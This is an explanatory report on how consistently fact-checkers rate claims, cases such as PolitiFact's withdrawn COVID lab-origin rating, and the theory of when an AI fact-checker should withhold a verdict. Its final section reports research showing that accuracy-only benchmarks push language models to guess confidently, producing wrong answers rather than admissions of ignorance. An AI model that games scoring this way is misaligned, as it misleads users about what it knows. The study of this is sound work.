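Lee and colleagues used software to compare far more claims. They collected 11,639 fact-checks by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact from January 2016 to August 2022, and matched claims whose summaries used similar words. They found a PolitiFact counterpart for 749 of the Snopes claims. After they merged "Pants on Fire" with "False", 521 of the 749 (69.6%) had the same rating.

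The researchers then read the 228 mismatched pairs and sorted them by cause:

- In 98 pairs the rating systems differed. Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam" that PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59 pairs the organisations had focused on different aspects of the claim.
- In 57 pairs the claims only looked alike. Snopes had rated "True" a claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, while PolitiFact had rated "False" a claim that only one person died that day.
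- In 13 pairs Snopes had said "Unproven" and PolitiFact "False", which the researchers put down to timing.
- One pair was a contradiction.

The contradiction was about a column in which Ben Carson, who later joined Trump's cabinet, wrote that anyone caught in voter fraud should face deportation and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants in the country illegally, and gave a "Mostly True" rating to the claim that Carson wanted to strip such people of citizenship. PolitiFact pointed out that "anyone" could include any American and chose "Mostly False". Even this dispute was about wording, since both organisations were reading the same column.

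From one contradiction in 749, Lee and colleagues infer a high level of agreement. Whether their adjustment explains the other disagreements or defines them away depends on which cause it removes. The table below recalculates the result from their counts, first leaving out the 57 pairs that were not the same claim and then treating one further cause at a time as agreement:

| What counts as agreement | Pairs that agree | Share |
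|---|---|---|
| Same rating, all 749 pairs | 521 of 749 | 69.6% |
| Same rating, without the 57 pairs of different claims | 521 of 692 | 75.3% |
| Also the 98 differences in rating system | 619 of 692 | 89.5% |
| Also the 59 differences in focus | 678 of 692 | 98.0% |
| Also the 13 cases of "Unproven" against "False" | 691 of 692 | 99.9% |

Leaving out the 57 pairs is clearly right, because two people who answer different questions have not disagreed. The researchers read only the mismatched pairs, so some of the 521 pairs with matching verdicts may also answer different questions. Setting aside the 98 is mostly reasonable, since a photograph that Snopes calls "Miscaptioned" and PolitiFact calls "False" has received much the same verdict from both.

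The 59 differences in focus are harder to dismiss. Snopes gave a rating of "False" to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022, and PolitiFact gave it "Mostly False". Both found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact was more lenient because a 2022 spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets. The organisations agreed on every fact and differed on whether office budgets have any bearing on a claim about pay. Making that judgement is part of rating a claim, so counting the case as agreement shows only that their reporting was consistent.

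The last 13 pairs matter most for deciding when to withhold a verdict. On April 9, 2021, Snopes rated "Unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "False" and mentioned that Snopes had found it unproven. New evidence may have emerged in between, but PolitiFact's burden-of-proof rule would tend to produce such pairs even without it. The count doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If some of the 13 pairs result from the burden-of-proof rule, the organisations disagree about what to tell people when evidence is missing.

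### Fact-checkers who rate the same material separately

Hired fact-checkers can't choose their claims, so they have to rate the awkward ones too. Allen and colleagues obtained articles that Facebook's systems had picked out, mainly because they were likely to mislead or had spread widely. Three experienced freelancers researched 207 of them. After a trial round of 20 articles with feedback, they worked without contacting one another and rated each article "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure". All three gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7% (Fleiss' kappa = 0.38). They also scored each article's accuracy on a finer scale, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. When the researchers discussed the trial round with the fact-checkers, they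 found that the disagreements were reasoned, not careless.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, needed verdicts on articles that were only a day or two old. They hired groups of six professional fact-checkers from leading national media organisations, who could answer "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". Agreement among the fact-checkers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. The researchers took the most common answer as correct, and in one set of 155 popular news articles that answer was "could not determine" for 16, or about 10%. This gives a rough idea of how often a careful AI system might have to withhold a verdict on fresh news.

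Disagreement among the fact-checkers also affected the evidence for the study's main finding, that people who searched online became more likely to believe false articles. The researchers repeated the analysis using only articles that would still have been labeled false if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction, but on the main true-or-false measure it was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. The smaller number of articles may partly explain this.

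In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged claims from chatbots' answers about politics and current events. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39 on a test set of about 300 claims. Experts in the same project reached 0.83 when they classified the sources that chatbots cited, so judging claims seems to be harder. Raters had to choose "true" or "false", and were told to reserve "false" for claims that the evidence clearly contradicted. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply this standard. One claim, for example, was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts can know exactly which governments have said so and still disagree about whether that supports "most".

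The *NewsBench* instructions also required experts to rate ambiguous claims as "true". An expert who found little evidence either way could not record that, so the labels can't be used to train a model to abstain or to test whether it does.

The lowest figure comes from medicine. In the final round of *Decide less, communicate more*, five clinical experts judged the same five health claims from Reddit, using summaries of clinical trials, and kappa for the overall verdict was 0.12. That figure overstates the disagreement, because 20 of the 25 judgements were that no relevant trial had turned up, and all five experts said so for three of the claims. When one answer is that common, chance agreement is very high and a few exceptions pull kappa towards zero. Five claims are also too few for a reliable estimate. The study is more useful for showing that most of the claims could not be settled from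 the trials, even though the researchers had tried to filter out claims that trials can't test.

### Why published checks agree more often

Part of the gap arises because Lee and colleagues report percentages while Allen and colleagues report kappa. In Allen and colleagues' data, two fact-checkers chosen at random would have given an article the same rating about 63% of the time (all of the 49.3%, plus a third of the 42.0%). Snopes and PolitiFact matched on 75% of the claims that were really the same, before adjusting for differences between their rating systems. The remaining gap is real but much smaller than it appears when comparing "one contradiction in 749" with "a kappa of 0.38".

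Selection probably explains much of the rest. Fact-checkers often drop claims that nobody can settle, and a comparison of two organisations' published checks can include only the claims that both kept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 claims are clear and 40 are murky, and that two organisations would agree on 95% of the clear claims and half of the murky ones. If both rated everything, they would agree on 57 + 20 = 77 claims, or 77%. Now suppose that each publishes all its clear checks but drops half of the murky ones, without knowing what the other has dropped. They would then have only 10 murky claims in common, and would agree on 57 + 5 = 62 of the 70 claims they share. That is 89%, a rise of 12 points, although neither organisation has become more consistent.

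Published verdicts also come from teams, so one person's unusual reading is less likely to reach the public. Allen and colleagues have evidence that pooling judgements helps. They gave the same articles to three freelancers and four professional journalists. The journalists' individual scores correlated at 0.67 on average, close to the freelancers' 0.62, but the two groups' average scores correlated at 0.81.

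Organisations also read each other's work, as PolitiFact did with DMX, whereas the hired freelancers worked alone. The freelancers also started from a whole article and had to decide for themselves what its central claim was. Two people who pick different claims may give different ratings without disagreeing about either claim.

Like the hired fact-checkers, a chatbot gets murky questions as well as clear ones. The high agreement between published checks is therefore a poor guide to how often those questions will have an answer that professionals would accept.

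### Whether agreement shows that the verdicts are right

Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in 2013 that fact-checkers often rate claims that have no determinate answer. As Nieminen and Sankari (2021) summarize the critique in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, fact-checkers rate predictions, and also causal claims, which are difficult to test. They give a single rating to several statements combined. They also have to choose the context for a claim, and people in politics can legitimately dispute that choice. Uscinski and Butler concluded that the ratings were highly subjective.

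Amazeen responded in 2015 with evidence that different fact-checkers had reached consistent verdicts in samples of political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. If the claims had no determinate answers, organisations working separately should have disagreed much more. Another complaint was that fact-checkers choose their claims unsystematically and so give a false picture of which politicians are honest. She argued that their purpose is to inform people about particular claims, not to show who lies most.

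Uscinski replied in the same year that agreement is not the same as accuracy, which is logically correct. Two fact-checkers who rely on the same faulty government statistic will agree and both be wrong. They may also share assumptions about which experts to trust. Agreement among more organisations adds little evidence if they all used the same source.

Still, consistency is some evidence that most checked claims do have an answer, because it would be hard to explain if fact-checkers were merely expressing personal opinions. How much it proves depends on what the checkers agree about. Amazeen's figures treat every degree of inaccuracy alike, so they support the judgement that something is wrong with a statement, but not the choice between "Half True" and "Mostly False". The evidence from Lim and from Markowitz and colleagues suggests that Uscinski and Butler have a much stronger case against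 ratings in the middle of the scale than against those at its ends.

Nieminen and Sankari tested part of the critique on a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks from 2007 to 2019. They judged that 11% were about claims nobody could check in practice. For example, PolitiFact gave "Mostly True" to Mitt Romney's prediction that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain. Experts thought this plausible, but nobody could yet know whether it was true. PolitiFact also rated Trump's claim that he had been tougher on Russia than Barack Obama, though there is no agreed measure of toughness.

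In another 33% of the sample, a single rating covered more than one claim. For example, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans need mental healthcare, that Iowa has only 64 public beds for it, and that numbers elsewhere are similar. PolitiFact rated the whole statement "Mostly True", so a reader who sees only the rating can't tell which part to doubt. PolitiFact found that the first part was right and that the second was right by one way of counting. The third looks doubtful, since Iowa had two beds per 100,000 people, compared with 11.7 nationally.

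So the critique applies to a substantial minority of PolitiFact's work, though most of the sampled claims passed the checkability test. Nieminen and Sankari suggest a separate category for claims that can't be checked, so that fact-checkers could publish what they found without having to call the claim true or false. They also accept that the boundary is partly subjective. Another scholar could say that fact-checkers can reasonably assess toughness on Russia from sanctions and military aid.

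Their own coding shows that it is difficult to say *why* a claim can't be settled. The two agreed reasonably well on whether a claim was checkable, with an alpha of 0.70. On narrower questions they agreed less. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a claim was too vague and about zero for whether it was an opinion, partly because so few claims fell into that group. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 250 scientific claims paired with evidence. Two annotators chose the same main label for 94.4% of them, but among the 215 for which both thought the evidence insufficient, they gave the same reason only 54.9% of the time, a kappa of 0.36. An AI system that abstains should therefore describe the missing evidence in words, because even careful people often apply labels for the type of gap differently.

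### What disagreement means for scoring and answering

Human labels limit how well anyone can measure a model. Suppose a developer uses the ratings of one of the three freelancers in Allen and colleagues' study as the answer key. Another freelancer would score about 63% on average. A model with the same score would look mediocre, even though it matched the key as well as a professional does. A model that scored 95% would have learned one person's habits along with the facts. For this reason, Allen and colleagues warn against using a single fact-checker's ratings as "ground truth".

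They also tested politically balanced groups of 26 ordinary people, who saw only each article's headline, opening sentence and source. The groups' combined ratings identified true articles with 82.6% accuracy when the fact-checkers had been unanimous and 74.2% when they had not. Accuracy fell partly because the articles that divided fact-checkers were harder, and partly because the fact-checkers' verdicts, which served as the answer key, were in doubt. Testers of AI systems can separate a system's performance from flaws in the answer key only if they keep every rater's answer and report results for unanimous and divided claims separately.

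A model may also be right when the expert label it is scored against is wrong. Wilde and colleagues built an AI judge to imitate their experts, and it tended to mark too many claims as false. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts true. The AI judge was correct or had found a real ambiguity in 60% of them. For instance, one chatbot had said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force. The other 40% were ordinary mistakes. Scoring the AI judge only on agreement with the experts would therefore have counted many defensible answers as errors, though the review doesn't show that it was better than the experts.

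Developers can find some doubtful labels in advance by asking annotators how sure they are. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of whether AI-generated claims match their source documents, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.68 for claims where no annotator reported uncertainty and 0.38 where at least one did. A tester could use those reports to identify claims where abstaining should count as an acceptable answer.

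How an AI system should respond depends on what fact-checkers would disagree about. If they would differ only over how true or false a claim is, such as "False" versus "Mostly False", it can give the findings without a label. A chatbot asked about the congressional pay rise can say that members did not receive a 21% rise, that their salaries had not changed since 2009, and that their office budgets went up. Snopes and PolitiFact accept the substance of all this, so the difference in their ratings is not a reason to refuse to answer.

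The case for keeping ratings anyway is that readers like a quick summary. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that ratings are "snapshots" that draw readers into a longer, more nuanced article. A chatbot has less need for ratings because its user has already asked the question, and the first sentence of the reply can summarize the answer.

If the dispute is over wording, as with Carson's "anyone", the system can give an answer for each reading. If reasonable checkers would differ over whether the evidence is strong enough, it can say that the claim is probably false but that the evidence is too ambiguous for a firm verdict, as the fourth researcher did in the exercise by Markowitz and colleagues.

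## Interviews and case reports: how verdicts are reached and revised

Agreement figures cover only the verdicts fact-checkers reached. Researchers who interview fact-checkers or sit in on their meetings can learn how they reached those verdicts, and published corrections show some of the verdicts that were stronger than the evidence justified.

### How fact-checkers describe reaching a verdict

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers by video for about an hour each in June and July 2024. Three worked in Poland and the rest in Argentina, India, Ireland, Nigeria, Ukraine, the United States and Zimbabwe. Each talked through a claim they had recently checked.

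Several fact-checkers struggled to explain the final step of reaching a verdict. The director of a Polish organisation spoke of "instinct", and an Indian fact-checker said that after almost six years his mind picked out misinformation quickly. When the interviewers pressed them, they pointed to their evidence. Another Polish fact-checker's team in effect tests such intuitions. It lists its arguments at the top of the article, ends the list with the verdict, and goes back to work if the arguments don't support that verdict.

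Developers could use this test too. A chatbot can write plausible reasons for almost any verdict, so developers could give a second model the reasons without the verdict and have it choose the verdict they support. If the two verdicts differ, the system probably shouldn't give one yet.

The interviewees saw the appeal of one-word labels. Readers understand "false" at once, and some will remember nothing else, however long the article is. The Polish director still preferred sentences, because labels "make reality much simpler than it is". But he conceded that a writer can slant a sentence through the choice of verb. For example, a writer can report the same words with "the minister admitted" or "the minister said".

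Most were sceptical of software that gives verdicts, and wanted to check its work as an editor checks theirs. It would have to list its sources and search terms, and point to the passage or video frame behind each conclusion. Confidence scores did not help much. The director asked how 65 differed from 74. His compatriot said a bare "70%" would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome "I'm only 70% sure" if a reason followed, for instance that the main report came from a scientist with many retracted papers. Warren and colleagues add that a system should identify missing information, so a fact-checker can ask an expert for it.

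The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation must match what the software did. Three would accept a simplified account that readers could follow, while an American journalist worried about a tool "hallucinating the methodology". Her worry applies especially when a tool withholds a verdict, because "I searched the court records and found nothing" is useful only if the system did search them. Developers should therefore generate such statements from the search log instead of letting the model write them.

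Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the complaints about wrong answers concern the chatbots of 2024. The demand for sources is less likely to become outdated, because journalists need evidence they can publish even if the tool is accurate.

### Inside PolitiFact's meetings

People don't always describe their own work accurately, so direct observation is useful. Graves (2013), in *Deciding What's True*, reports on his visits to PolitiFact and FactCheck.org and on checks he wrote for PolitiFact. He watched more than 25 of the meetings in which three PolitiFact editors settle a rating. Most lasted 10 or 15 minutes, and few were contentious. He heard that the editors kept the reporter's proposed rating about 90% of the time.

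The editors sometimes reached agreement by changing what they were rating. In early 2011 Michele Bachmann, a Republican congresswoman, complained that the government had to "go out and buy my breast pump". A tax change had actually let people buy pumps from accounts funded with untaxed wages. The editors hesitated between "False" and "Barely True", then the name of the next rating up. They settled on "False" after narrowing the claim to the words "go out and buy", which seemed to rule out a partial subsidy.

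A harder case came the same month, when Mitt Romney said that more people were out of work in America than were working in Canada. Official unemployment figures made this false, but some wider definitions of "out of work" could make it true. One editor wanted a softer rating because the official figures leave out people who have given up looking for a job. The panel met twice more and replaced an undecided member before it settled on "False", and the reporter agreed to add some sympathy for the unemployed. Before answering, an AI system could check a claim under each common definition to see whether the verdict changes.

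In one of his own checks, Graves examined a claim by the Fox News host Glenn Beck that Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood had openly said it wanted to declare war on Israel. Graves traced the claim through *The Jerusalem Post* and a Hebrew business newspaper to an Iranian broadcaster's interview with one man, who had spoken of preparing for war. To judge whether the man spoke for the Brotherhood, Graves relied on four scholars who said that he was not on its governing council and that Beck had misrepresented its aims. PolitiFact rated the claim "False".

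No single document settled that check. Graves later argued in *Anatomy of a fact check* (2017) that verification in unsettled times depends on whether the facts fit together. This is reasonable when direct proof is unavailable, though consistent sources can share the same mistake.

### Deadlines and abandoned checks

Live fact-checking leaves little time for any of this. Steen Steensen, Bente Kalsnes and Oscar Westlund observed and interviewed staff at the Norwegian organisation Faktisk.no, which checked politicians live during the 2021 election campaign. According to OsloMet's *Two new open access SCAM peer-reviewed articles in 2023* (2023), they found that the live checks confirmed what people already believed to be true. One would expect this if a checker has minutes to answer and can rely only on established knowledge. Chatbots always answer this quickly, so a new or disputed claim is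 a good candidate for a provisional answer.

Nobody seems to have counted how many checks fact-checkers abandon because they cannot settle the claim. Three of Warren and colleagues' ten interviewees recalled abandoning checks for this reason, but the study does not report how many. In *Border Patrol* (2021), Singer surveyed fact-checkers around the world in 2018 and found that they produced about 16 checks a month on average, but she gives no figure for those they dropped. PolitiFact kept an internal spreadsheet of claims it might check, but editors could pass over a claim for many reasons, so the unchecked claims do not show how many could not be settled.

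The number of unrecorded abandoned checks could be large. If an organisation published 16 checks a month and abandoned four for lack of evidence, it would be withholding a verdict on a fifth of the claims it investigated, and its archive would not show them. AI developers could easily keep a better record, because their systems can log every abstention and the reason for it.

Fact-checkers have motives both to withhold verdicts too often and to issue them too readily. Singer's respondents worried a lot about getting something wrong, which is a reason to drop a doubtful check. But many also see their work as a way to counter timid reporting. Michael Dobbs, who founded *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, described it as a move away from journalism that "never takes a position on anything".

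### PolitiFact and the laboratory origin of COVID-19

PolitiFact's best-known reversal began with a television interview on September 15, 2020. Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had worked at the University of Hong Kong, told Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the COVID-19 virus "actually is not from nature" but is "a man-made virus created in the lab." She also said the Chinese government had released it intentionally.

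In *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) rated the quoted claim "Pants on Fire" the next day. He relied mainly on *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a March 2020 paper that reported that its analyses clearly showed the virus was not a laboratory construct. He also quoted the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert. Yan's own paper had appeared in an open online repository, not a peer-reviewed journal, and groups linked to the political strategist Steve Bannon had backed it. Funke wrote to her and got no reply.

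Funke wrote that the virus's genetic structure "rules out" manipulation, a firmer conclusion than some of his sources had given. Fauci had said that the evidence was "very, very strongly leaning" against deliberate manipulation, and the WHO's spokeswoman had called an animal origin "probable". The health authorities were probably drawing on much the same genetic research, so their agreement added less support than agreement among four independent sources would have.

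On May 17, 2021, PolitiFact removed the fact-check from its database pending a review. Its editors explained that some of the original sources had said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that this was "now more widely disputed". They now considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". PolitiFact has no rating with that meaning among its six, and the old rating could have stood under a strict reading of its timing rule.

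The note mentions no new finding about the virus. An article for Poynter (2021), which owns PolitiFact, describes how opinion shifted that spring. On May 5 the science writer Nicholas Wade argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a laboratory leak deserved serious consideration. Nine days later, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for an independent investigation. Two better-known events came too late to explain the withdrawal. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on May 23 that three workers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sought hospital care in November 2019, and on May 26 President Biden ordered another intelligence review.

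Facebook had labelled the Carlson clip as false information by the time Funke's article appeared. It also removed posts that made the laboratory claim, until it reversed that ban in 2021. An overconfident verdict therefore led to more than an embarrassing correction, because users could not share a claim that scientists were starting to debate.

Much of the trouble came from treating several claims as one. Carlson had asked Yan why she believed the virus "came from a lab in Wuhan", which could also describe an accident with a natural virus. The evidence in September 2020 supported a different answer for each version:

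| Claim | Evidence at the time | A fair verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists engineered the virus | Published genetic analyses found no sign of it | Unlikely, and Yan had not shown it |
| A natural virus escaped from a laboratory by accident | No direct evidence, but nobody had ruled it out | Unproven |
| China released the virus on purpose | The US Defense Intelligence Agency knew of no credible evidence | Unsupported |

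Funke's article did distinguish between these, and said an accidental escape remained possible. But few people who saw the "Pants on Fire" rating probably read that far. Even the Poynter article wrongly presents the rating as PolitiFact's dismissal of the leak theory.

The virus's origin was still unsettled in mid-2025. In 2023, US intelligence agencies reported that almost all of them thought the virus was not genetically engineered, but they were divided over whether people first caught it from an animal or through a laboratory accident. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a leak without data that China had not shared. Funke may well have been right that nobody engineered the virus, but he was wrong to call the idea ridiculous and the matter closed.

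### Voice of San Diego and the missing study

Fact-checkers can also be too cautious. In February 2014 the local news site Voice of San Diego introduced its "Unfounded" rating for statements that it could neither prove nor disprove. It first applied the rating to a written claim by Michael Robertson, a technology entrepreneur, that two-thirds of minimum-wage workers get a raise within a year. His source was a ten-year-old study that put the share at 62.6%, using data that ended in 2002. One of its authors could not say whether the figure still held after the recession and knew of no newer research, and the site's reporter found none.

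About a week later, the research director of the Employment Policies Institute, a group that opposed minimum-wage increases and had funded the old study, emailed her a newer one, which two economists had published in December 2013 with data up to 2012. It found that 65.9% of minimum-wage workers who stayed in work earned more than the minimum a year later. But 16.6% had left the workforce and 5.9% had become unemployed. Only 77.5% were still working, so about 51% of all the minimum-wage workers earned more a year later. The site changed its rating to "A Stretch", its label for a claim with some truth but missing context.

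When the site said there wasn't enough evidence, the evidence had existed for about two months. For that week, the site told readers following a live debate about the minimum wage that nobody knew the answer. It could have told them that Robertson's figure was roughly right for people who kept working and too high for everyone else. The harm was small, though nobody measured it, and it would have been larger if the institute had had no interest in sending a correction.

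The reporter then had to decide whether to reopen other "Unfounded" ratings. She imagined a politician who boasts about the results of a new law before any data exist. If figures support the boast a year later, she wrote, the rating should stand, because the politician had no proof at the time. Like PolitiFact's timing rule, her reasoning focuses on the speaker more than the claim, so a chatbot should still update its answer, whether the evidence is new or the first search missed it. The developer needs to know which happened, since only a missed study means the search needs fixing.

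### Google's Reviewed Claims

Google's case shows that a carefully worded verdict can become misleading when software attaches it to something else. In November 2017, Google began to show "Reviewed Claims" in the search panel for certain news publishers, which listed fact-checks of claims the publisher had supposedly made.

Lurie and Mustafaraj, in *'Highly Partisan' and 'Blatantly Wrong'*, audited the feature in January 2018 and found it in the results for 59 publishers. Of the 221 fact-checks displayed, 128 (58%) neither mentioned nor linked to the publisher. The researchers concluded that Google was using an algorithm to match existing fact-checks to articles, a practice its public documentation did not disclose.

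The conservative site *The Daily Caller* objected to one match. Its article reported that Robert Mueller, who was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, had hired a donor to Hillary Clinton. Google matched the article with a *Washington Post* check of the claim that Mueller's team "are all Hillary Clinton supporters", which the article had not made. The *Post* confirmed that its check never mentioned *The Daily Caller*. Lurie and Mustafaraj leave open whether the check was still relevant, because the article quoted a politician who doubted the investigation's independence and the *Post* had discussed that issue. A fact-check can be useful background to an article without being a verdict on it.

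An "unproven" rating caused a similar dispute. *The Federalist*, another conservative site, had mentioned in one sentence that a woman accused Bill Clinton of raping her while he was at Oxford. Google matched the article to a Snopes check of whether the university had expelled him over the accusation, a claim *The Federalist* had never made. A reader could easily have taken "unproven" as a comment on the accusation or on the site's reporting.

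Lurie and Mustafaraj found no evidence that Google had deliberately targeted conservative sites, though many publishers alleged bias against conservatives and more right-leaning sites than left-leaning ones had the panel (31 against 14, with another 14 classed as conspiracy, pseudoscience or fake news). Google chose publishers by the proportion of their articles that fact-checkers had examined, so a claim rated true counted the same as one rated "Pants on Fire". Google withdrew the feature that January and blamed bugs.

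The same risk arises whenever a chatbot answers from an existing fact-check. The chatbot should compare the user's wording with the claim the fact-checker rated, and tell the user if they differ. Publishers who disputed a match also had nobody useful to ask, because Google's help page referred them to the fact-checkers, who had not made the match. An AI developer that does the matching should handle complaints about it.

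### Dating, archiving and reopening AI verdicts

These cases can't show how often fact-checkers are too confident or too cautious. People wrote about them because something had gone wrong, and a needless "unproven" verdict that nobody challenges leaves no record. They do show that both errors happen, and their details suggest some precautions.

Dating a verdict is the simplest precaution. PolitiFact's trainers told new staff to include the full date in all their work, because "We're going to be around in 100 years." An AI verdict needs the date of the claim and the date of the search. "As of September 16, 2020, published genetic analyses show no sign of engineering" would have remained accurate about the evidence on that day, whatever scientists concluded later.

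PolitiFact also kept the text of its withdrawn check online with a note at the top, so anyone can see what it got wrong. But the page still ends with "We rate it Pants on Fire!", and software that extracts the rating without the note will repeat a verdict PolitiFact no longer holds. Developers whose systems use fact-checks should look for such notes, and fact-checkers could help by marking the rating itself as withdrawn.

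In 2011 PolitiFact renamed its "Barely True" rating "Mostly False" and applied the new name to old checks. Graves thinks editors might have rated some of those statements "Half True" if the harsher name had been in use at the time. A developer who changes an AI system's labels should therefore keep old verdicts under their original labels.

Corrections are harder to deliver when the original answer appeared in a private conversation. Someone who asked a chatbot about Yan in September would probably never have learned that the answer had changed by May. For claims that many people ask about, a developer could publish a dated page with every version of the answer and have the chatbot link to it.

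A complaint is a good reason to review a verdict but not to change it. In 2012 PolitiFact rated Romney's claim that White House policy had hurt women disproportionately "Mostly False". His campaign objected, partly because two of the experts PolitiFact consulted had ties to President Obama. PolitiFact published the complaint, interviewed four more economists and kept the rating. In San Diego the complaint came from an equally interested party, but it included a study that the reporter could check.

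AI systems can repeat a search with little effort, so they can recheck verdicts without waiting for complaints. This works best if the system states with each verdict what evidence would change it, such as "wage data from after 2002" for Robertson's claim. Any change then has to reach everyone who acted on the old verdict. PolitiFact was a partner in Meta's fact-checking programme until April 2025, and a platform that has restricted a post because of a rating needs to know when the fact-checker withdraws the rating.

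## The theory of when to abstain

PolitiFact gave too firm a verdict on Yan's claim about the virus, and Voice of San Diego withheld a verdict that published data could have supported. A rule for abstaining has to weigh these two kinds of mistake against each other. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives such a rule for pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts inputs into categories and can "reject" an input instead of guessing. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe rejection as a third decision that expresses doubt. They give the example of classifying tumours, where a misdiagnosis can do severe harm and a reliable answer takes scientific expertise.

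### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong verdict costs W and an abstention costs A. If a checker's best verdict has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × W on average. Abstaining costs A. The checker should therefore give the verdict when

(1 − p) × W < A, or equivalently p > 1 − A/W

If a wrong verdict does 10 units of harm (W = 10) and abstaining does 1 (A = 1), the threshold for giving a verdict is a 90% chance of being right. A verdict with a 95% chance of being right does 0.5 units of harm on average, half as much as abstaining, while one with an 80% chance does 2 units, twice as much as abstaining. Only the ratio of A to W matters, so a developer doesn't have to measure harm in any particular unit, but does have to decide how many missing verdicts are as bad as one wrong one. If A is more than half of W, the threshold falls below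 50%. The checker should then never abstain on a true-or-false claim, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

The two possible errors often do different amounts of harm. Suppose a resident posts that her town's tap water is contaminated. If a checker wrongly calls this false, people will drink contaminated water, whereas a wrong "true" will lead them to buy bottled water for a few days. Let the harm be 20 for a wrong "false" and 10 for a wrong "true", with A still at 1. The checker now needs to be 95% sure (1 − 1/20) before he says "false", but only 90% sure before he says "true". He should abstain whenever the chance that the water is contaminated is between 5% and 90%. For an accusation of bribery, a wrong "true" might do more harm than a wrong "false", since it could ruin an innocent person.

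### Coverage against selective accuracy

A higher threshold makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but leaves more claims without a verdict. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this the risk-coverage trade-off. Risk is the error rate among the verdicts given, or 100% minus selective accuracy.

Suppose a system receives 100 claims. Its verdicts would have a 98% chance of being right on 40 of them, 85% on another 30 and 60% on the last 30. An abstention costs 1:

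| Claims that get a verdict | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Total cost if W = 10 | Total cost if W = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 98% group | 40% | 98.0% | 68 | 64 |
| The 98% and 85% groups | 70% | 92.4% | 83 | 56.5 |
| All | 100% | 82.7% | 173 | 86.5 |

The system should answer only the easiest 40 claims if the penalty for a wrong verdict (W) is 10, but the easiest 70 if it is 5. A better search can improve the whole trade-off. If it raised accuracy on the middle group from 85% to 95%, the system could answer 70 claims with a total penalty of 53, even at W = 10.

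The 90% threshold applies to each claim separately. At W = 10, the middle row has a higher loss than the top row, even though its selective accuracy of 92.4% is above the threshold. The easy claims raise its average accuracy, but each verdict in the 85% group has an average loss of 1.5, against 1 for abstaining.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an approach in which the developer sets a maximum error rate and the system gives as many verdicts as it can within that limit. The developer does not have to decide how bad an abstention is compared with an error, and a promise that at most one verdict in ten is wrong is easy to explain to the public. But in this example, a 10% limit would allow verdicts on all 70 of the easier claims and five of the hardest, because about 7.3 errors in 75 verdicts is still under 10%. Those five verdicts would be little better than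 coin tosses, so a developer who prefers an error limit should check it separately for easy and hard claims.

### Why models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace a model's wrong guesses to two stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, and an isolated fact like a birthday follows no pattern that would let the model work it out. Under their simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model would be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers choose between models by their test scores, and most tests discourage such admissions. When a right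 answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors.

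Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the tester wants the model to have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = [p(1 − t) − t(1 − p)]/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

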